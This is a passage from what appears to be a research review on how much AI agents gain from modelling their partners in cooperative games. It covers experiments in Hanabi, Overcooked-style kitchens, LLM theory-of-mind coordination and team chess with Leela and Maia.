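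Hu and colleagues tested two Hanabi agents with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew the game but were not experts. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with them, and an agent from earlier work on self-play averaged 9.15. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. That score was a poor guide to how it would do with the club players. The club players may have differed from the agents in both skill and conventions, so isolating the effect of weaker play would require less skilled partners who follow the same conventions as the agents.

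### Repeatability, upper limits and clumsiness

The lever game also weakens the argument that optimal partners make results repeatable, because nine different partners can all be optimal. A laboratory therefore has to share either the partner itself or the method that produced it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that sharing the method can work. They varied details of the code behind Other-Play in Yōkai, such as the learning-rate schedule and the network's initial weights, to imitate what separate laboratories might write. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The experiment covered one method in one game, but it suggests that another laboratory could produce an equivalent population of partners from a written description.

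Experiments with imperfect partners can be just as repeatable, as long as the partners stay fixed. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their simulated humans on a server, and anyone who registers an experiment in advance can play 1,000 games with them. Every ego agent therefore plays with the same partners, whose scores are almost two points below the best in Hanabi.

With an optimal partner, researchers can also know the highest possible score. In the corridor, a score of 7 out of 10 with an optimal partner leaves 3 points to gain, whereas 7 with an erratic partner might be the best anyone could do. This is an advantage in small games that researchers can solve exactly. In Hanabi, the limit is uncertain even with an optimal partner, because some deals make 25 impossible and nobody knows the best achievable average. With a weaker partner, researchers can estimate the limit by training an agent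 specifically for that partner, as they would to estimate the value of modelling.

The most persuasive of these arguments is that a skilled partner keeps researchers from mistaking clumsiness for a failure to cooperate. If a cook keeps dropping onions, researchers can learn little from a low score about whether the pair understood each other. For this reason, Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of the 22 versions of their code for Yōkai, because the agents in those versions averaged less than 5 points in self-play. The remaining scores were more likely to reflect coordination than incompetence.

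But their threshold of 5 was well below the 7.5 that the best Yōkai agents reach in self-play. The precaution requires only a minimum level of skill, which a partner can meet without being close to optimal. It also matters less when a study compares two ego agents that differ only in whether they model the partner. Both play with the same clumsy cook, so his dropped onions lower both scores, and any reliable difference between them must come from how they respond to him. His mistakes add noise, so researchers may need more games to detect that difference.

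## Experiments on what a model of the partner is worth

Lim and colleagues built two planners for their kitchen that differ only in whether they infer what the other cook is doing. Both choose jobs by the softmax rule with β = 0.5. The planner that makes this inference starts by assigning equal probability to every job the other cook might be doing. It then simulates a hundred likely moves for each job and updates the probabilities based on the other cook's latest move.

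If both cooks would choose the same job, the modelling planner leaves it to the other cook when that cook is closer. The choice depends on distance because both cooks value a job equally before subtracting the walking distance. If the other cook is two steps from an onion and the modelling planner is five steps away, the planner removes fetching that onion from its list and chooses again from the remaining jobs.

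This rule assumes that the nearer cook will do the job, however skilled that cook is, so the planner would also give way to a nearer cook who is slow or easily distracted. The job might then go undone for a while, and modelling the partner could lower the score.

### Gains from avoiding the same job

Of the 111 human participants, 27 played with the basic planner, 28 with the modelling planner, and 56 in pairs without speaking or gesturing. Each person played all five kitchens for 500 time steps. A dish earned 150 points, minus one for every step between the order and the delivery. Lim and colleagues also ran 30 simulations of each pairing of planners. Replacing a basic planner with a modelling one raised the team's score with every kind of partner.

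| Partner | Average gain in points per game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |
| A modelling planner | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| A basic planner | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |

Two basic planners averaged about 488 points across the five kitchens. Giving one planner a model of its partner raised the score by roughly 5%, and giving both planners a model raised it by 18%. When both planners go for the same job and only one has a model, the clash ends early only if that planner is farther from the job, but when both have models, whichever is farther away gives way. This explains why two models beat one, but not why the second raised the score by more than twice as much as the first.

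Partner models also helped larger teams. In simulations with two, three and four cooks, each extra cook added about 378 points, and each cook with a partner model added about 54 points more than a cook without one. Lim and colleagues also found that this gain was greater in larger teams, and concluded that cooks with partner models help one another. The two-cook results support that conclusion more directly, because the larger-team analysis tested whether the gain grew with the total number of cooks, not with the number who had partner models. That analysis also used few games, with only two runs per kitchen for each make-up of a four-cook team.

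Pairs of people scored higher than any team that included a planner, although Lim and colleagues call their planners optimal. In one winding kitchen, some pairs learned to pass onions across the chopping board. One cook fetched and chopped an onion in a single step, and the other carried it to the pot in three, whereas a cook working alone needed eight. The planners had no way to learn this. They were competent but not near-optimal, and the scores could have been much higher.

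### Which kitchens showed the gain

Two basic planners averaged 131, 200, 420, 690 and 998 points in the five kitchens. Relative to these scores, modelling the partner helped most in the three kitchens where the planners scored lowest. This may be because high scores left less for modelling to add, but two other aspects of the experiment could also explain the pattern.

The first explanation, which Lim and colleagues favour, is that jobs were far apart in the three low-scoring kitchens, so a wasted trip lost more time there. The second is that they divided each score by the basic planners' score in the same kitchen. A gain of 26.8 points is 20% of 131 but less than 3% of 998, so the same gain in every kitchen would have looked largest in the low-scoring ones.

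Lim and colleagues had expected modelling to help in the two high-scoring kitchens as well, because each cook there was closer to different jobs. It may have helped less because a planner that favours nearby jobs already divides the work sensibly there. The cooks seldom choose the same job, so there are few clashes to prevent. If so, the benefit was small because the best response rarely depended on the partner's intention, whatever the score.

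### Identical partners with changing intentions

The formula for the value of partner modelling, V, covers differences between partners that last for the whole game. All of the basic planners follow the same policy, so there are no partner types to learn about, but modelling a basic planner still added 26.8 points. The planner's chosen job changes during the game. At β = 0.5 that choice is partly random, so watching the planner walk gives information about its job that the state of the kitchen does not.

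A strictly rational planner would always take the job with the highest value after accounting for the walk. An agent that knew this could work out the planner's choice from the state of the kitchen, except when two jobs tied. The benefit of watching the planner might therefore shrink as β rises, but Lim and colleagues kept β at 0.5 throughout.

The comparison is also between modelling the partner and ignoring the partner, which is a weaker baseline than the best fixed policy. Both cooks' positions are visible, so a planner could leave each job to the nearest cook without inferring anyone's intentions, and this might have captured some of the gain.

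### Partners who are fast at one job

A partner's abilities last longer than its intentions, so an agent has more time to learn about them. Mon-Williams and colleagues studied whether an agent would learn to track its partner's abilities without a built-in partner model. Their ego agent was a recurrent network, which updates its memory at every step. Training rewarded the agent for delivering soup and, early on, for the steps leading to a delivery, but never for predicting its partner.

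Mon-Williams and colleagues gave each partner one waiting time for preparing ingredients and another for serving. They drew these times from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps in tests. Some test partners were less novel than others, since 2 and 3 appear in both lists. The ego agent could use an extra action at any step to set which of the two jobs its partner did.

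In these tests, the ego agent delivered more soup than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster. Its advantage over the single-partner network came from training with varied partners, which could have taught it a more robust general policy as well as how to tell partners apart. The job assignments are therefore better evidence that it modelled its partners than the score alone.

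To test whether the network retained information about the partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's two speeds from the network's internal state. At the start of a game, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the ego agent gained experience with its partner.

They were most accurate for the ego agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs. They were much less accurate for a network that had met the same range of partners but could not influence them, even though Mon-Williams and colleagues switched the partner between jobs so the network could observe both speeds. Training rewards an agent that assigns jobs for remembering who is quick at what, because it makes more soup with that information, while an agent that cannot assign jobs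 has fewer ways to use it.

The probes also recovered more information about the partner from the single-partner network than from the one that could not assign jobs. Yet the single-partner network had never needed to tell partners apart, and it delivered less soup than the main agent. A network can evidently store information about its partner as a by-product of tracking events in the kitchen. An accurate probe therefore shows that the information is present, but researchers need behavioural evidence to show that the agent uses it.

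Replacing the partner during a game provides such evidence. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent whose partner changed partway through half of its games. They then gave it a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and replaced that partner halfway through the 600-step game with one who had the opposite strengths. In all three kitchens tested, the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and the rate of soup production recovered. A policy that had only learned a good average division of labour would not be expected to make that change.

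### Blind cooks and erratic partners

In a third experiment, the ego agent could see only its own square, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partner prepared ingredients, and Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the partner's competence by making some of its actions random. The six test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The ego agent had to judge its partner from indirect evidence, such as whether it found soup ready when it reached the pot.

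Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The 1.08 is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory cannot keep track of the kitchen either. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, although it again combines the effect of recognising a partner with the effect of varied training.

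The choice of test partners also favoured adaptation. Three were nearly perfect and three were nearly useless, so the ego agent had good reason to rely on the skilled partners and take over much of the work from the others. The average over all six does not show how much adapting would help with a partner that acted at random 40% or 60% of the time. Such a partner would be harder to classify, but misjudging it might do less harm.

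This experiment also qualifies the finding about assigning jobs. The blind agent's partner only prepared ingredients, so the ego agent could not change the partner's role. It could still change its own, for example by preparing more ingredients when the partner was unreliable. It seems that knowledge of the partner can be useful when an agent controls either the partner or its own share of the work.

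### Choosing among specialists

Similarly skilled partners can also differ in strategy. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared an agent that identifies its partner's strategy with one trained to play acceptably with every strategy. They trained ten pairs of Overcooked agents and gave each agent small random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs developed different habits. They grouped the pairs by how well their members played together and trained one specialist for each group. In a large open kitchen, for instance, they found three groups.

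During a game, the agent chooses which specialist to use. Ni and colleagues trained one network per group to predict a partner's next job, such as taking an onion from a particular pile, and a general network to do the same for partners from any group. The agent compares each group network's predictions with the general network's, adds up the differences since the game began, and uses the specialist whose group fits best. It starts with a random specialist because it has no evidence yet.

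Ni and colleagues tested the agent in seven kitchens with ten partners it had not met in training. It matched or beat the single generalist in six of the kitchens when both cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. The specialists together probably received more training than the generalist, which could account for some of the advantage. However, scores fell when Ni and colleagues kept the specialists but removed the method for selecting among them, and also when the agent reconsidered its choice less often.

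The number of training partners also mattered. In a small signalling game, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other player guesses the number or declines to guess. Pairs develop private codes, much like the Hanabi agents. The generalist did about as well as the agent that selected specialists when there were only a few codes in training, but it fell behind as the number of codes grew. Ni and colleagues found a similar trend in the Counter Circuit kitchen. When they increased the training pool from 5 partners to 75, both agents improved, but the one that chose among specialists improved more.

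A generalist that observes its partner may learn to adapt without a separate partner model, and this is easier when there are few codes to learn. The tie with few partners therefore does not mean that adapting was useless. The comparison measures what explicit modelling adds to whatever adaptation the generalist has already learned, and that amount can be zero even when V is large.

The method also depends on partners being reasonably skilled. Ni and colleagues labelled an agent's intention at each point in a recorded game as the next job it carried out. As they acknowledge, this assumes that agents do not change their minds midway and have enough control to do what they intend. A cook who sets out for a plate and picks up an onion by mistake would get the wrong label. Their partners differed in habits rather than in graded skill, and they left out two kitchens because they could not easily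 train high-scoring agents there. Their results therefore support modelling among capable partners with different strategies, but do not show how well the method would work with clumsy ones.

### Reasoning too much about the partner

A partner model can lower the score if it is wrong about how the partner thinks. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents built on Llama 3.3, an open language model from late 2024. An order-0 agent responds to the situation without modelling its partner. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action, and responds to that. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

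In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Each round earns 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75. The agents start on the same option, and in one version they see only their partner's previous choice. If both have order 0, each tries to differ from the other's last choice, so both switch and match again. If both have order 1, each expects the other to switch, so both stay and keep matching. An order 0 agent and an order 1 agent succeed together because the first switches while the second stays.

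Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small, symmetrical version of the Overcooked kitchen. They measured how many steps a pair needed to finish the task and counted a failure as 100 steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Two-option game (points out of 75) | Kitchen (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49 to 51 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95 to 99 |
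| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |

Giving the ego agent a model of its partner, which moves it from order 0 to order 1, raises the score in this game from 0 to 75 when the partner is of order 0 and lowers it from 75 to 0 when the partner is of order 1. A study that used only one of these partners could therefore conclude either that theory of mind helps or that it hurts, depending on which partner it used.

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It keeps three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and records how often each one's predictions are wrong. One version always relies on the hypothetical partner with the fewest errors. This version scored 70 to 75 points with every fixed-order partner and finished the kitchen task in 44 to 52 steps.

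However, this version scored 0 in the two-option game when paired with a copy of itself. Both agents revised their estimates in the same way at the same time, so they kept clashing. A method that adapts well to fixed partners can therefore fail when the partner is adapting too. Another version chooses among the hypothetical partners at random, giving less weight to those that have made more errors. Two copies of it averaged 68 points together, because the randomness let one agent change while the other did not.

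### Less predictable agents, smaller differences

All of these agents made nearly deterministic choices. Mu and colleagues had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1. They then raised it to 0.9 and added a third option, so that two of the three choices would succeed against any choice by the partner. The averages below treat all pairings with compatible orders alike, and likewise all pairings with incompatible orders.

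| Version of the game | Compatible orders | Incompatible orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, low temperature, last choice visible | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Three options, high temperature, last choice visible | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| Two options, low temperature, running totals visible | 75 | 12 | 63 |
| Three options, high temperature, running totals visible | 66 | 51 | 15 |

In this experiment, the more predictable agents gained more from matching their partner's reasoning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if near-optimal play hid the benefit of modelling. It fits the corridor example, in which capable partners called for different responses and randomness made it less useful to tell them apart. Reliable agents whose plans clash can repeat the same mistake for the whole game, while erratic agents sometimes escape it by accident. Two players who tossed coins in the two-option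 game would average 37.5 points, far more than two careful reasoners with incompatible orders.

Mu and colleagues changed the temperature and added a third option at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from randomness. The third option makes success easier even without coordination, since two players who chose at random would average 50 points instead of 37.5. The researchers also changed the temperature for both agents at once. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

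They also tested the adaptive agents in the kitchen with a mix of partners, including some that did not use a language model. The two versions averaged 48 and 49 steps. An agent trained by reinforcement learning within a population of partners, with no explicit theory of mind, averaged 49. Individual games varied by much more than one step, so the kitchen results do not clearly favor the explicit partner model over ordinary training with varied partners.

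### When a partner model made no difference

A study can find no benefit from a partner model, even when the possible gain is large, because the model is poor. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) reports such a case. A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, and the team's score depends on how many victims they rescue. In some trials, one room is best for both players whatever the other does. In others, they do best by choosing the same room, so that the firefighter can suppress the fire, or by splitting up to reach more victims.

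One artificial partner learned from its own choices and their results. The other also predicted which room its teammate would choose and picked the best room given that prediction. In simulations, a pair with one agent of each kind did better than two agents of the same kind, mainly when the players needed to split up. The mixed pair had no advantage when one room was always best, as the formula for V implies.

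The advantage disappeared with human teammates. Seow and colleagues kept data from 194 participants and scaled each trial's score from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Teams averaged 0.64 with the predicting agent, 0.65 with the simpler agent, 0.86 with an optimal artificial partner, and 0.54 with a random one. A better partner could therefore have raised the scores, though some of the gap between 0.65 and 0.86 may reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the teammate.

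Inaccurate predictions were a likely cause. The standard model of a human teammate matched at most 65% of people's choices, while random guessing between two rooms would match half. Fitting the model to each participant raised the figure to 80% within five rounds of three trials. In later simulations that replayed the participants' recorded choices, the fitted model improved the predicting agent's results in the trials that required splitting up. The recorded choices could not change in response to the agent's new ones, so the improvement might differ with live participants.

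*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that an agent's theory-of-mind module had no significant effect on team performance. The 68 participants made burgers in a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Each participant played with the module switched on and with it switched off. Teams did not score significantly higher with it on, but participants understood the agent better and felt that it understood them better.

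Two features of the design may explain why this result differs from the 121.8-point gain that Lim and colleagues measured with people. Zhang and colleagues' module wrote a short description of the person's habits every 75 time steps in a 500-step game. These updates were frequent enough to capture a preference for preparing ingredients, but far too infrequent to reflect that the person is walking towards the lettuce now. Lim and colleagues' planner used the latest move to avoid duplicating a job already under way.

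The other feature is the comparison agent, which was Zhang and colleagues' language model with the module switched off. It still received the recent history of the game, including the person's actions, so it could respond to what the person was doing without a written description of their habits. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using information about the partner, whereas Lim and colleagues' basic planner ignored the other cook's intentions. A non-significant result from 68 people is also compatible with a modest benefit from the module.

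Researchers can directly check an agent's model of its partner if they know the right answer. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models negotiating over five issues. Each negotiator had private priorities, so this was not a common-payoff task. The models named their partner's top priority correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Li and colleagues then gave a model the record of a negotiation it had not taken part in, and priorities of its own. It was right 67% of the time when its priorities matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 52% of the time when they were reversed.

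The record contained the same evidence in both cases, so some of the apparent insight came from assuming that the other party wanted the same things. A similar mistake could go unnoticed in a cooperation study. A skilled agent that assumed its partner was equally skilled would look like a good judge of partners as long as every partner was near-optimal. Testing it with less capable partners would show whether it had learned anything about its partners.

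### Varying both agents' skill

None of these studies varied the ego agent's skill, the partner's skill and the use of a partner model all together. Lim and colleagues changed only the modelling and kept the planners' skill fixed. Ni and colleagues varied their partners' strategies. Mu and colleagues made both agents more random at the same time. Seow and colleagues included partners ranging from random to optimal, but these were alternatives to the modelling agent rather than more or less skilled versions of it.

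Mon-Williams and colleagues come closest, because they varied the partners' speeds and also tried different speeds for the ego agent while designing the experiment. An ego agent that waited less than two steps between actions settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities. This agrees with the delegation example, in which an ego agent that could earn enough alone gained nothing from knowing its partner. They give no scores for these other speeds, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unknown whether a fast ego agent would still ignore its partner in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone.

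## What happens when a near-optimal agent is given a weaker partner

An agent that learns by self-play practises only with a partner that shares its skill and habits. Carroll and colleagues measured how much worse such an agent does when its partner plays like a person. They recorded between 12 and 17 long games by pairs of people in each of the five standard kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained a program on each half to imitate human play. One imitator could be used to train the agents under study, and the other served as the test partner.

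They compared agents trained with copies of themselves, in a population of three, and with the available imitator. The self-play and population agents did very well with their own training partners, but with the test partner they struggled to match what an imitator would have scored in their place. The agent trained with an imitator scored considerably more. Part of the self-play agent's loss was unavoidable, because the test partner's limits held the score down. But the self-play agent also scored well below the "gold standard" agent, which was trained directly with the test partner. Since both agents had the same partner, this gap came from the self-play agent's own policy.

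Some of the failures had little to do with the partner's skill. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the upper pot, so they stood waiting for a soup from it while the person sensibly filled the lower one. A slow partner was more clearly the problem for a near-optimal planner, which expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. Its score fell sharply because human-like cooks move much more slowly. The score recovered when Carroll and colleagues gave the planner an exact model of its partner, but when they gave it the other imitator as a model, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves.

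Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitator did better than both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. However, Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person seemed to be testing the agent's limits, and with those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The effect was also smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around an agent's habits, which the imitators could not do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later found that such imitators cover only part of the range of human play.

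Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from unfamiliar situations, and that more varied self-play can prevent a good deal of it. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) started self-play games from situations that had arisen between separately trained agents. In Counter Circuit, this raised the average score of paired agents that had never practised together from 59 to 140. Jha and colleagues used self-play across a huge variety of generated kitchens. In games with 80 people, their agent outscored ordinary self-play agents trained in the test kitchens. It scored less than the best specialised agent, and they suggest that going along with people who play poorly can lower the score.

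### Leela and Maia on the same side

Team chess separates skill from familiarity more cleanly, because researchers can choose the weak partner's level and give the strong player an exact model of that partner. The strong player also can't manage alone. In the coin-flip (tag-team) format, the weak player makes about half of the team's moves. In hand and brain, the weak player makes every move, after the strong player (the "brain") names the type of piece to move.

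The strong player in Hamade and colleagues' baseline team is Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself. They limited its search to 1,500 positions a move, but its estimated rating was still about 3050, well above any human player's. The weak player is Maia 1100, which uses the same general kind of neural network but learned to predict the moves of people rated about 1100 on a chess website. It does not search ahead. In hand and brain, it picks at random among the moves it predicts are likely for the named piece, so its teammate cannot predict it perfectly.

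Leela's superhuman strength helps such a partner surprisingly little. Hamade and colleagues measured results by win-share, the average score per game when a win counts as one, a draw as a half and a loss as zero. In ordinary chess, Maia's win-share against Leela was zero. But when Maia played alone against a team with Leela as the brain and another copy of Maia as the hand, it scored 40%. Leela's advice had raised the hand's win-share only from the 50% expected between two copies of Maia to about 60%.

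A near-optimal agent can do badly with a weaker partner, partly because a strong move may need an equally strong follow-up. In hand-and-brain chess, one player (the brain) names a type of piece and a teammate (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described choosing weaker moves when he is the brain for a less skilled hand, because they suit his partner better. Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent that try to do the same.

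### Three agents that expect a weak partner

The search agent explores many possible sequences of moves, concentrating on those that Maia would be likely to play and using Maia to evaluate the resulting positions. It never uses Leela, but the search lets it choose better moves than Maia does without search.

In the coin-flip format, the look-ahead agent takes five promising moves and simulates the next two turns after each, one by the opponents and one by its own team. Either the strong or the weak player on each team may take its turn, so there are four equally likely cases. The agent predicts the other three players' moves with models of them, uses Leela to estimate the chance of winning in each case, and chooses the move with the highest average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its hand is likely to make with each type of piece.

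A weaker partner can change which move is best. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the strong player or Maia makes the team's next move. An aggressive move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong player is chosen, but only 30% if Maia is. A quieter move gives 65% and 55%. The aggressive move is better for a strong player acting alone, but with the coin toss it averages 55%, while the quieter move averages 60%.

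The retrained agent starts as a copy of Leela's network. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, then used most of them to adjust the network's choice of moves and its estimates of who was winning. The agent could therefore learn which positions go wrong once Maia takes a turn, without simulating Maia during play. They repeated the training eight times for the coin-flip format to check that the result was not luck. The win-shares ranged from 53.5% to 56%.

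Each agent then partnered with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. The table also gives each agent's win-share against Leela in ordinary chess. The retrained agent has two scores for ordinary chess because Hamade and colleagues trained a separate version for each format.

| Strong player | Coin-flip team against Leela's team | Hand-and-brain team against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
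|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% (coin-flip version only) |
| Retrained agent | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (coin-flip), 4.5% (hand and brain) |
| Maia 1100, as a control | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three partner-aware agents beat Leela's team in both formats, but those that can play ordinary chess lose badly to Leela, so their advantage cannot come from being stronger players. A score in ordinary chess corresponds to a self-play score in a kitchen, and here it ranks the players in the wrong order for teamwork.

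Another possible explanation is that Leela is too strong to suit Maia, so any weaker and more similar teammate would do better. Hamade and colleagues tested this by using Maia itself as the strong player. No teammate could be more similar to Maia, yet the team won only 7.5% of the points in the coin-flip format and 27.5% in hand and brain, so weakness and similarity were not enough. However, the control doesn't match the search agent's strength. Maia and the search agent both score close to zero against Leela, and scores that low don't show how much stronger the search makes the agent.

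The main experiment measured how much performance an agent loses by planning for the wrong partner. This also differs from the value of partner modelling as defined earlier, because there was only one type of weak partner and the agent had nothing to find out during the game. The loss was large even though the strong player was superhuman. In this task, using a near-optimal ego agent does not hide the benefit of taking its partner into account, because the agent depends on that partner throughout the game.

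### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find the source of the advantage, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In the look-ahead agent's coin-flip games, its own moves reduced that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its Maia teammate's moves reduced it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. The look-ahead agent's own moves were therefore slightly less accurate than Leela's, but the difference between the two Maias was four times as large and in the look-ahead agent's favor.

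That difference could arise because the agent's partner played better or because the opposing weak player played worse. Hamade and colleagues looked for three effects.

*Tricking* means making the opposing Maia err on its next move. The measure compares the opposing Maia's errors just after the strong player moved with those just after the strong player's teammate moved. The opposing Maia lost an extra 1.38 points after the look-ahead agent's moves, 0.54 after the search agent's and 0.25 after the retrained agent's. Leela's moves had no such effect.

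*Helping* means reducing a partner's errors on the team's next move. The look-ahead agent reduced them by 1.88 points when Leela made the opposing move in between, and by 0.61 when the opposing Maia made it. The search agent reduced them by about 0.4 points. Hamade and colleagues found no clear helping effect for the retrained agent.

*Longer-run effects* appear when neither strong player has moved for two turns. The search agent's Maia partner still made smaller errors than the opposing Maia, by 0.56 points, and the retrained agent's partner did so by 0.37 points. These agents seem to steer the game towards positions that suit their team. We cannot tell whether such positions help the partner or hurt the opponent, because the measure subtracts one Maia's errors from the other's. The look-ahead agent had no longer-run benefit, which makes sense because it plans only two turns ahead.

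Hamade and colleagues also built two restricted versions of the look-ahead agent. One considered only the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not plan to help its partner. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia. The trapping version scored 62.5% against Leela's team and the helping version 57%, compared with 66.5% for the full agent.

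A large part of the look-ahead agent's success therefore comes from exploiting the other team's weak player, which is skilful but not cooperative. A kitchen has no opposing team to trap, so the 57% is a better guide than the 66.5% to how much planning for a weak partner can help in a common-payoff task. The 57% is still a gain, since two equal teams would each score 50%.

The same problem arises in hand and brain, where the search agent did best. It named the type of piece its hand would have moved anyway more often than Leela did, and the hand's own choice matched the search agent's preferred move on 60% of turns, compared with 44% for Leela. Agreement alone does not explain this result, because a Maia with no brain to overrule it scored only 40%. When the search agent steered its hand to a better move, it saved its team 4.3 points on average, less than Leela's 5.4. But the opponents then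 lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela's corrections. The teams faced different positions, so this comparison is rough, but it again suggests that some of the advantage came from the opponents' mistakes.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes an agent that plays a cooking game without opponents and trained with partners at several stages of learning. At one spot in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion and can put it in either of two pots. It usually uses the nearest pot when its partner is well trained, since it can expect the partner to add an onion there too. With a poorly trained partner, the agent more often uses the other pot, to make sure that at least one soup gets made. This adjustment to the partner's skill can only help the team, although the paper does not measure how many points it is worth.

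### Equal strength, different style

An agent built for one weak player may not suit another. Hamade and colleagues tested this first with Maia 1900, which imitates players at about the 83rd percentile. They built new versions of all three agents for it, in both formats, and then swapped the weak players.

All six agents built for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when they played with Maia 1100, though some only narrowly. Of the six built for Maia 1100, three lost when they played with Maia 1900, and the worst scored 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for the weaker player take more risks to set traps, which leaves them in a worse position when a better opponent avoids the trap. An agent built for the better player sets fewer traps, so it misses some chances against a weak opponent but doesn't worsen its own position.

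Hamade and colleagues then replaced Maia with Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on a conventional search of possible moves. They cut its search until it played at about the level of Maia 1100, though in a very different style. The look-ahead agent's coin-flip results with all three weak players are below.

| Look-ahead agent built for | With Maia 1100 | With Maia 1900 | With weakened Stockfish |
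|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 53% | 44% |
| Maia 1900 | 55% | 65.5% | not reported |
| Weakened Stockfish | 43.5% | not reported | 55% |

The agent built for Maia 1100 coped better with a much stronger player of the same family than with an equally strong player of another kind. Both versions of the retrained agent also lost to Leela's team when their partners were switched. The version built for Maia scored 44% with Stockfish, and the version built for Stockfish scored 48.5% with Maia.

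The table allows a rough estimate of how much a team gains from knowing its weak player in advance. If half of the games involve Maia 1100 and half Maia 1900, a team that always used the right look-ahead agent would average 66%, while the best single agent in the table would average about 60%, so knowing the weak player's level adds nearly 6 points. If the games are instead split between Maia 1100 and the weakened Stockfish, which are equally strong but differ in style, the averages are about 61% and 55%. Knowing the weak player's style therefore helps almost as much as knowing its level. An agent built for the whole mixture might narrow both gaps, and both gaps include whatever the agent gains by tricking opponents.

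Earlier research on Maia helps explain why the switch to Stockfish failed. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how well chess programs predict the moves of people at different ratings. The strongest version of Stockfish was the best predictor at almost every level, which suggests that a shallower search does not make Stockfish play like a weak person. Versions of Leela from earlier in its training predicted people somewhat better, but none was especially suited to any one level. Each of the nine Maia models was trained on human games in a narrow band of ratings and predicted best near that band.

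Skill and style are therefore separate variables, and a rating measures only skill. A weakened Stockfish and a person rated 1100 may win equally often but make different mistakes in different positions.

Style also varies among people of similar strength. Hamade and colleagues used models fine-tuned to imitate 23 individual players rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave the look-ahead agent only the generic Maia nearest to each player's rating. The agent beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23 players, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. Its median score was 53.3%, so knowing a player's approximate rating kept some of the benefit, but much less than an exact model would have. In a separate test with a player rated 1950, the look-ahead agent scored 53% using the generic Maia 1900 and 66.5% using a model of that player. Because the two ratings were close, most of the difference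 probably reflects the player's individual style.

These exact models were the programs that chose the weak player's moves, so the agents knew more about their partners than they could about a real teammate. No people took part in the chess experiments. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) later had people play hand and brain with an AI teammate, but it studied how they switch between the two roles, not whether partner-aware agents would help them win.

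## How partners of different skill are produced

In the chess experiments, a weakened Stockfish and Maia 1100 played at about the same level, but look-ahead agents built for one lost when they were paired with the other. The way researchers weaken a partner can therefore matter as much as how weak it becomes. Each common method changes something besides skill, such as how predictable the partner is or which conventions it follows.

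### Saved stages of training

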